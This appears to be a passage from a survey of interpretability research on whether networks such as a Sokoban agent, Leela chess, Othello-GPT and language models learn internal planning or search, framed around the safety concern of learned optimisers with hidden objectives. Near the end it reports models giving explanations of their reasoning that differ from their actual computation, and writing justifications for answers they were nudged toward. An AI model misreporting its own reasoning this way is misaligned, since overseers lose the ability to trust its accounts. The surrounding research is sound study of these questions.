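This doesn't show that the network compares complete lines. The probabilities of all moves must add up to one, so anything that weakens one of two favourites tends to strengthen the other. The network might score each first move separately, with a bonus for a promising follow-up, and compare only the final scores. Cruz concedes that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

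### When other preferences win

Even when the look-ahead finds the right move, the network may not play it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* applied the network's final stage to the activations after each layer, which shows the move it would choose at that point. In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first at an earlier layer but was later overtaken by another. The researchers collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on them. The network still represented the future moves, and those representations still influenced its output. A probe identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles the network solved.

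Most of the forgotten solutions involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. The researchers suspected that it had learned to favour safety. They adjusted the activations near the end of the network so that it placed less weight on reducing the opponent's threats, and it then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network solved 519 more after the same change but failed 129 that it had previously solved.

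On the forgotten puzzles, the tree search that produces Leela's training targets gave the correct move an average of 93% of its simulations, so the training objective did not cause the errors. The preference for safety probably helps in ordinary positions and carries over to rare ones where it does harm. The late layers still improve play overall, raising the network's rating from 1,117 three layers before the end to 2,268 at the output.

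This makes it misleading to call the whole network an optimiser. In the forgotten puzzles, look-ahead influences the move, but heuristics can outweigh it. Such a system could contain a search procedure without reliably pursuing the search's objective.

### Which parts of the definition the networks meet

The table compares the two networks on the elements of Hubinger and colleagues' definition and on whether their procedures work outside training conditions.

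| | Sokoban network | Leela's network |
|---|---|---|
| Stores future moves | Yes, often dozens of steps ahead | Yes in selected puzzles, though only weakly for the seventh move |
| Compares alternatives | Yes, between competing routes | Possibly, since two lines can both affect the choice |
| Represents an objective or value | Partly: it marks the targets, but a route's strength ignores its length | No separate value found for each line |
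| Works on unfamiliar problems | With extra boxes and on some larger boards, but not on very long routes | On puzzles unlikely to have occurred in training, but untested with changed rules |

Leela's network has an output that estimates who will win from the current position. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, this output rated the position after the correct move higher than the position after the move the network preferred. But the researchers got these estimates by playing each move and running the network again, so the result doesn't show that the network estimates the value of each line while it is choosing a move.

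The Sokoban network is therefore a reasonable but limited example of a learned optimiser. The evidence on Leela supports look-ahead but does not establish whether the network searches.

### How far the evidence extends

The chess puzzles are far from typical positions. In 83% of those that Jenner and colleagues kept after filtering, up from 47% before, the first two moves land on the same square, usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. Their results were weaker when the two squares differed. The network may rely much more on heuristics in ordinary play.

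Both networks also have designs that suit planning. The Sokoban network applies the same local weights at every square and repeats them over time, so it needs to learn only once how to extend a route. The argument from compression depends on this kind of reuse. A recurrent network without the board-like layout solved only 74% of the levels. In Leela, the input for each square includes the squares that some piece could reach from it in one move, so the network doesn't have to learn that part of the rules. Recurrence is probably not essential, since Bush et al. and Taufeeque et al. both found plans in feedforward networks trained on Sokoban.

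These findings come from a small number of networks. Taufeeque and colleagues found path channels and plan-extension kernels in four more networks of the same design, trained from different random starts, and found the competition between routes in most of them. The chess interventions all used a single Leela network.

In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a group of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and asked whether such networks form internal plans. The agents had no internet access and were not given Bush and colleagues' results. Du and Chung divided the original paper into 11 findings, and the agents replicated an average of 8.33 of them over three runs. They did best at finding plans with probes and less well at changing behaviour through interventions, and they missed the bidirectional search.

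This gives some support to the claim that the plans exist in the network. The support is not fully independent, because Chung was also an author of the original paper, and that paper may have been in the AI models' training data. The agents also studied an already trained network, so their work can't show how often training produces a network that plans.

Taufeeque and colleagues examined copies of their network saved during training and found that the weights that make routes compete formed between 10 and 19 million steps, less than 1% of the way through. Bush and colleagues likewise found that plans became readable at about the same time as the network began to benefit from extra thinking time. Gradient descent evidently reached this solution easily, whereas networks trained on graph problems often failed to learn to search.

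One plausible reason gradient descent found the Sokoban network's planning procedure is that parts of it are useful before the whole is complete. A network that can extend a route by only two squares can already solve part of an easy level and earn points for it, and each further square helps with a few more levels. Leela's look-ahead is weaker evidence about what gradient descent discovers, because Leela was trained to match the results of a tree search, while the Sokoban network learned only from rewards.

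## Heuristics and planning inside language models

Language models train on far more varied data than any game-playing network, so if the argument from varied tasks is right, they should rely heavily on general procedures. Researchers have tested this mostly on narrow skills, such as arithmetic and rhyming, where they can trace the computation. They have found large collections of partial rules and some short-range planning within a single forward pass. Search is much easier to find in the text that models write before they answer.

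### Arithmetic from partial rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined how four language models complete arithmetic prompts such as "226 − 68 =". Their main example was Llama3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights that reads each number up to 1,000 as a single token. Activation patching showed that a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where feedforward layers in the second half of the network produce the answer. About 200 units (1.5%) in each of these layers were enough to produce correct answers.

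Most of these units respond to one simple pattern. One becomes active for subtractions with an answer between 150 and 180, and slightly raises the probability of the numbers in that range. A rule like this can't give the answer alone, but several together can. If a second rule favoured answers ending in 8 and a third favoured answers from 140 to 165, only 158 would fit all three. The researchers matched 91% of the important units to a recognisable type of rule.

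They then switched off all the units for one type of rule at a time. Accuracy on the sums that rule covers fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95%, more than on other sums. Saved copies of another model, Pythia-6.9B, showed the rules building up gradually during training, with no sign that they had replaced an earlier method. The reachability argument predicts this gradual growth for heuristics.

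The result counts against the idea that training always finds the most compact general method. It doesn't show that training favours heuristics over search, because the method of addition taught in schools compares no alternatives and so isn't a search either. Nikankin and colleagues caution that a model that receives each number as a single token can't easily work digit by digit, and that models that receive separate digits might do something different.

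Partial rules can also be widely useful. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimates that the sum is near 92. Another part works like a table entry for numbers ending in 6 and 9, giving a sum that ends in 5. The network combines the two results to get 95.

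The same table entry was active when the model predicted the publication year of volume 36 of a journal founded around 1960. When the researchers replaced it with the entry for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. Varied training seems to have produced a rule that the model reuses across many contexts but that covers only part of one calculation, so a choice between specific rules and a general procedure is too simple.

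### Othello moves and planetary orbits

In Othello, two players place discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move flips any opposing discs that it traps in a line. Othello-GPT is an eight-layer transformer that learned to predict legal moves by training on move lists from random games. Earlier researchers found that a linear probe could read the state of the board from the model's activations, and that editing the board state in those activations changed the moves the model predicted.

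*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from 2024, examined how the network works out the state of the board. When a player moves at A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, one rule makes the network treat B4, C4 and D4 as more likely to belong to the opponent. This is sometimes wrong, and later layers then correct it. Other units detect patterns that make a particular move legal. Units in three of the later layers detected 75% of the 1,036 such patterns almost perfectly.

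The researchers concluded that the network probably uses many independent local rules, though they couldn't rule out that it also uses a single compact algorithm. Commenters pointed out that the two are hard to tell apart. An ordinary program for finding legal moves loops over the squares and makes a series of local checks. If a transformer ran all the checks at once, they would look like many unrelated rules. An exact calculation of the board may also take up to 60 steps in sequence, one for each move, while the network has only eight layers, so rules that are usually right may be close to the best it can do.

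Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that predicts orbits also learns the law behind them. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million sequences, each from a different simulated solar system. It predicted positions almost perfectly in systems it had never seen. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, which follows Newton's law,

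$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and the sun, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant.

When Vafa and colleagues searched for the formula that best described the network's predictions, they got a different wrong one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't depend on distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time. The researchers concluded that the transformer had learned piecemeal heuristics.

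The original training used varied solar systems, but the only task was to predict where the planets would be next. Newton's law has little advantage on that task, since the path of a planet on an elliptical orbit can be predicted without any notion of force. In terms of the toy model, millions of solar systems may count as very few instances.

How the data was encoded also mattered. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, noticed that the original experiment had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin an unrelated starting code, so the network had to learn which positions were close together. It did so poorly. With continuous coordinates and some noise added during training, a transformer learned to fit ellipses. When the researchers also limited its attention to the most recent positions, it developed a representation of forces.

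This works because Newton's law gives the next position from the last two. For a short interval $\Delta t$ and a sun of mass $M$ at the origin,

$$\mathbf{r}_{t+1} \approx 2\mathbf{r}_t - \mathbf{r}_{t-1} - \frac{GM\,\mathbf{r}_t}{|\mathbf{r}_t|^3}\,\Delta t^2.$$

A network with a short memory can't rely on curve-fitting, because two points aren't enough to determine an ellipse. Curve-fitting and the alternative are both general solutions, and neither involves search. With equally varied data, the network learned one or the other depending on its architecture.

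### A rhyme chosen before the line

The best-known evidence of planning in a language model comes from rhyming couplets. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a first line ending in "grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". To find out whether the model had planned the rhyme or only looked for one at the end of the line, the researchers built a substitute for parts of the network out of 30 million features, each of which tends to be active for one recognisable concept.

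Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features helped produce "like" in the middle of the line, which set up a comparison with a rabbit. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a differently structured line that ended in "habit". In a random sample of 25 poems, they inserted the features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with the corresponding word 70% of the time.

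So the model can choose a word in advance and write towards it. Such planning may not be routine, since the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, though their methods may have missed some. They say the methods give satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose to publish cases where the methods worked.

### Whether planning grows with model size

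*Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025) reports that probes can predict features of a model's answer before the model starts writing, and that they do better on larger models within the same family. The paper treats this as planning. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, object that a model's output can be predictable without a plan. For example, a probe could predict many future steps of a model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6. Hanna and Ameisen count a model as planning only if it has an internal representation of a future word that causes it both to write that word and to prepare for it.

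In their simplest test, models completed the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". A model about to write "accountant" should first write "an". They compared five sizes of Qwen-3, an open model family. The models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights always wrote "a", while the one with 14 billion wrote "an" in over 80% of the cases that needed it. When a model got such a case wrong, making its features for the planned word five times as strong often corrected the article.

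Couplets gave weaker results. Altering the rhyme features at the end of the first line changed the final rhyme about 40% of the time in the larger models. But the rest of the new line led up to the new rhyme no better than the old line did. The models mostly wrote without planning the line's ending until they neared it, and then retrieved the rhyme sound from the line before.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. They had each model write the second line of a rhyming couplet, in some cases after shifting its activations at the end of the first line towards a different rhyme. They then removed the first line and the last word of the second, and had the model fill in the missing word. In every model, the word fitted the rhyme the line was written for more often than expected by chance.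 When the activations had been shifted, the word fitted the new rhyme nearly as often, although the first line, and therefore the topic, had not changed. Planning was stronger in larger models and in those with extra training to follow instructions.

The two findings are compatible if the preparation happens late. In one of the models that Maar and colleagues examined closely, the attention heads that carry the rhyme mostly affected words near the end of the line, as in the phrase "bathed in golden light". Hanna and Ameisen likewise found a few features in their larger models involved in planning short phrases such as "in the night". This is planning over a few words, much less than a whole line.

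A third study, *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026), tested where the plan is stored by replacing the activations at one position with those from a prompt that had a different rhyme. The table shows how often the next line switched to the new rhyme.

| Model | Replaced at the rhyming word | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
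| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |

Probes could read rhyme information at the line break in all the largest models, and they did so better in larger models. But of the 14 models tested, only Gemma-3-27B made much use of the information at that point. The others could look back at the rhyming word when they needed it, which doesn't require a plan. These results come from only five pairs of prompts, but the difference is large.

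Size alone doesn't explain the pattern. Maar and colleagues could change the rhyme by intervening at the line break in a Gemma model with 9 billion weights, while Ma and Rui found almost no effect in a Llama model with 70 billion. Within a model family, though, planning tends to increase with size. The best models of late 2026 are far more capable than the ones tested, so these results don't show how far ahead the newer models plan.

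Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training puts little pressure on a model to plan. If the model wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", training supplies the correct "an", so the mistake doesn't affect later predictions. Reinforcement learning, in which the model continues from its own words, may reward planning more.

### Learning to search in writing

Reinforcement learning has had a much clearer effect on the reasoning that models write out. In *DeepSeek-R1*, published in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described training a model on mathematics and programming problems with answers that a computer can check. The first version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, started from a model that had learned only to predict text. It wrote a group of solutions to each problem, and each solution earned a reward $r_i$, mainly for a correct final answer. Training then made each solution more or less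 likely according to its advantage,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

If four of 16 solutions are correct and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct solution therefore has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training raises the probability of every token in the correct solutions, including any tokens where the model identifies a mistake and starts again, without anyone having to mark the individual steps.

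As training went on, the solutions grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. The model increasingly checked its work, abandoned failing approaches and tried others. Its accuracy on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The version that DeepSeek released for general use also learned from written examples, partly to make its reasoning easier to read.

If all 16 solutions are wrong, they earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. This is the reachability problem again, because the method depends on what the model could already do. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a 28% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, but a model that never solves it has no successes to learn from.

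Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues tested this dependence in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025). They trained two small models on a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A Qwen model, which already checked its work and backtracked sometimes, improved much more than a Llama model, which rarely did either. After the Llama model trained on examples of these habits, it improved about as much as the Qwen model, even when the examples ended in wrong answers.

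### Whether training creates the ability

Yang Yue and colleagues argued in 2025, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, that this training mostly amplifies abilities the model already has. They measured whether a model solves a problem at least once in $k$ attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of this is

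$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

Yue and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made good solutions more reliable but narrowed the range of problems a model could solve given many attempts. In several model families, the trained model did better with one attempt per problem, but the original did better with many. In a hypothetical case, the original model solves every problem 2% of the time, while the trained one always solves 80% of the problems and never solves the rest. With one attempt, the trained model solves 80% and the original 2%. With 256 attempts, the original solves over 99% and the trained model still solves 80%.

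Critics replied that with hundreds of attempts, a model can reach some correct answers through faulty reasoning. Others found gains that amplification doesn't easily explain. *ProRL* (2025) reports that a small model, after unusually long training on varied tasks, solved some problems it had previously failed however many attempts it was given. However, that model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), Lifan Yuan and colleagues first taught a model made-up operations on strings of letters. Reinforcement learning on combinations of two operations then enabled it to carry out longer combinations, whereas ordinary training on worked solutions did not.

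The dispute is partly about whether an ability counts as already present if it shows up only once in hundreds of attempts. The answer matters less for whether gradient descent can find search, because gradient descent also produced the original model. The more important uncertainty is how much that model copied from people. Its training text included written proofs, corrections and discussions of failed attempts, so it may have learned to search by imitation, and reinforcement learning may then have made it search more often and more effectively.

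### Whether written search makes the model an optimiser

A model that writes out a search can meet Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimiser. When GPT-5.5 solved Rodríguez Salgado's mazes, it wrote out candidate routes, and its objective was to find the shortest path, which the user had asked for. As the theorems on chain of thought predict, writing and rereading supply the serial steps that a forward pass lacks. The model solved few of the mazes when it had to answer immediately.

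The optimiser here is the model together with its text. A single forward pass might only propose the next step or detect an error, much as each pass of Ma and Sojoudi's network applied a fixed rule. This is good evidence that gradient descent can produce a system that searches, but weaker evidence for the original concern about hidden objectives, because the user supplies the goal and people can read the candidates.

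The text may not show how the model reached its answer, though. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described adding the ones and carrying the 1, which is not the method they had found inside it. Maar and colleagues cite earlier research in which models nudged towards a wrong answer often wrote reasoning to justify it. In such cases the model seems to have settled on the answer first, so what looks like a search in the text didn't produce it.

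### A mixture that is hard to detect

Some AI safety researchers predicted in 2023 that learned optimisation would be messy. Because a forward pass has no loops, they expected a transformer to combine fragments of search with many shortcuts. They compared a network to a chess grandmaster with one second to move, who has no time to search through possible lines of play and relies on heuristics shaped by years of doing so. On this view, the ability to plan improves gradually, with no clear point at which a network becomes an optimiser.

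One of their testable predictions concerned the knapsack problem, which is to pick the most valuable set of items that stays within a weight limit. They expected that a trained network would not rediscover the textbook method, which builds up a table of the best value for each smaller limit. A critic replied that a network might do so if it had enough layers to carry out the steps. The critic also thought that copying a search into several layers could be worth the space if many tasks used it.

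The evidence from language models mostly fits the messy view. Hanna and Ameisen found different mechanisms for choosing "an" and for completing couplets, and Maar and colleagues found that the attention heads that carry a rhyme contribute little when a model plans an answer to a question. Small networks trained on graphs and Sokoban have learned tidier procedures, but each had only one kind of problem to solve. The messy view's prediction also concerned a single forward pass, and the researchers who made it allowed that writing out reasoning could support more complicated planning.

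*Searching for Search*, an essay by researchers at the company Conjecture, argues that we don't have a reliable test for search in transformers. People often search without listing candidate solutions. A chess player, for example, may look for threats, and each threat rules out every plan that ignores it. A network might do the same in a compressed form. The obvious test, probing the activations for complete candidate solutions, would miss this kind of search. Finding no candidates would show only that the network doesn't store them in a format the probe can read.

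Positive results can also mislead, because a probe that seems to detect whether a king is safe may be responding to the number of pieces on the board. The essay suggests looking instead for a target that is separate from the rest of the procedure, since a general search has to accept different goals. If researchers changed the target, the rest of the computation should adapt to it.

The poetry experiments come close to this test, since inserting "green" at the line break often produced a line that led up to "green". But a system that steers towards a single stored word would produce the same result. To show that Claude 3.5 Haiku was searching, researchers would also need evidence that it compared "rabbit" with "habit" by how well each could end the line, which the experiments didn't test for.
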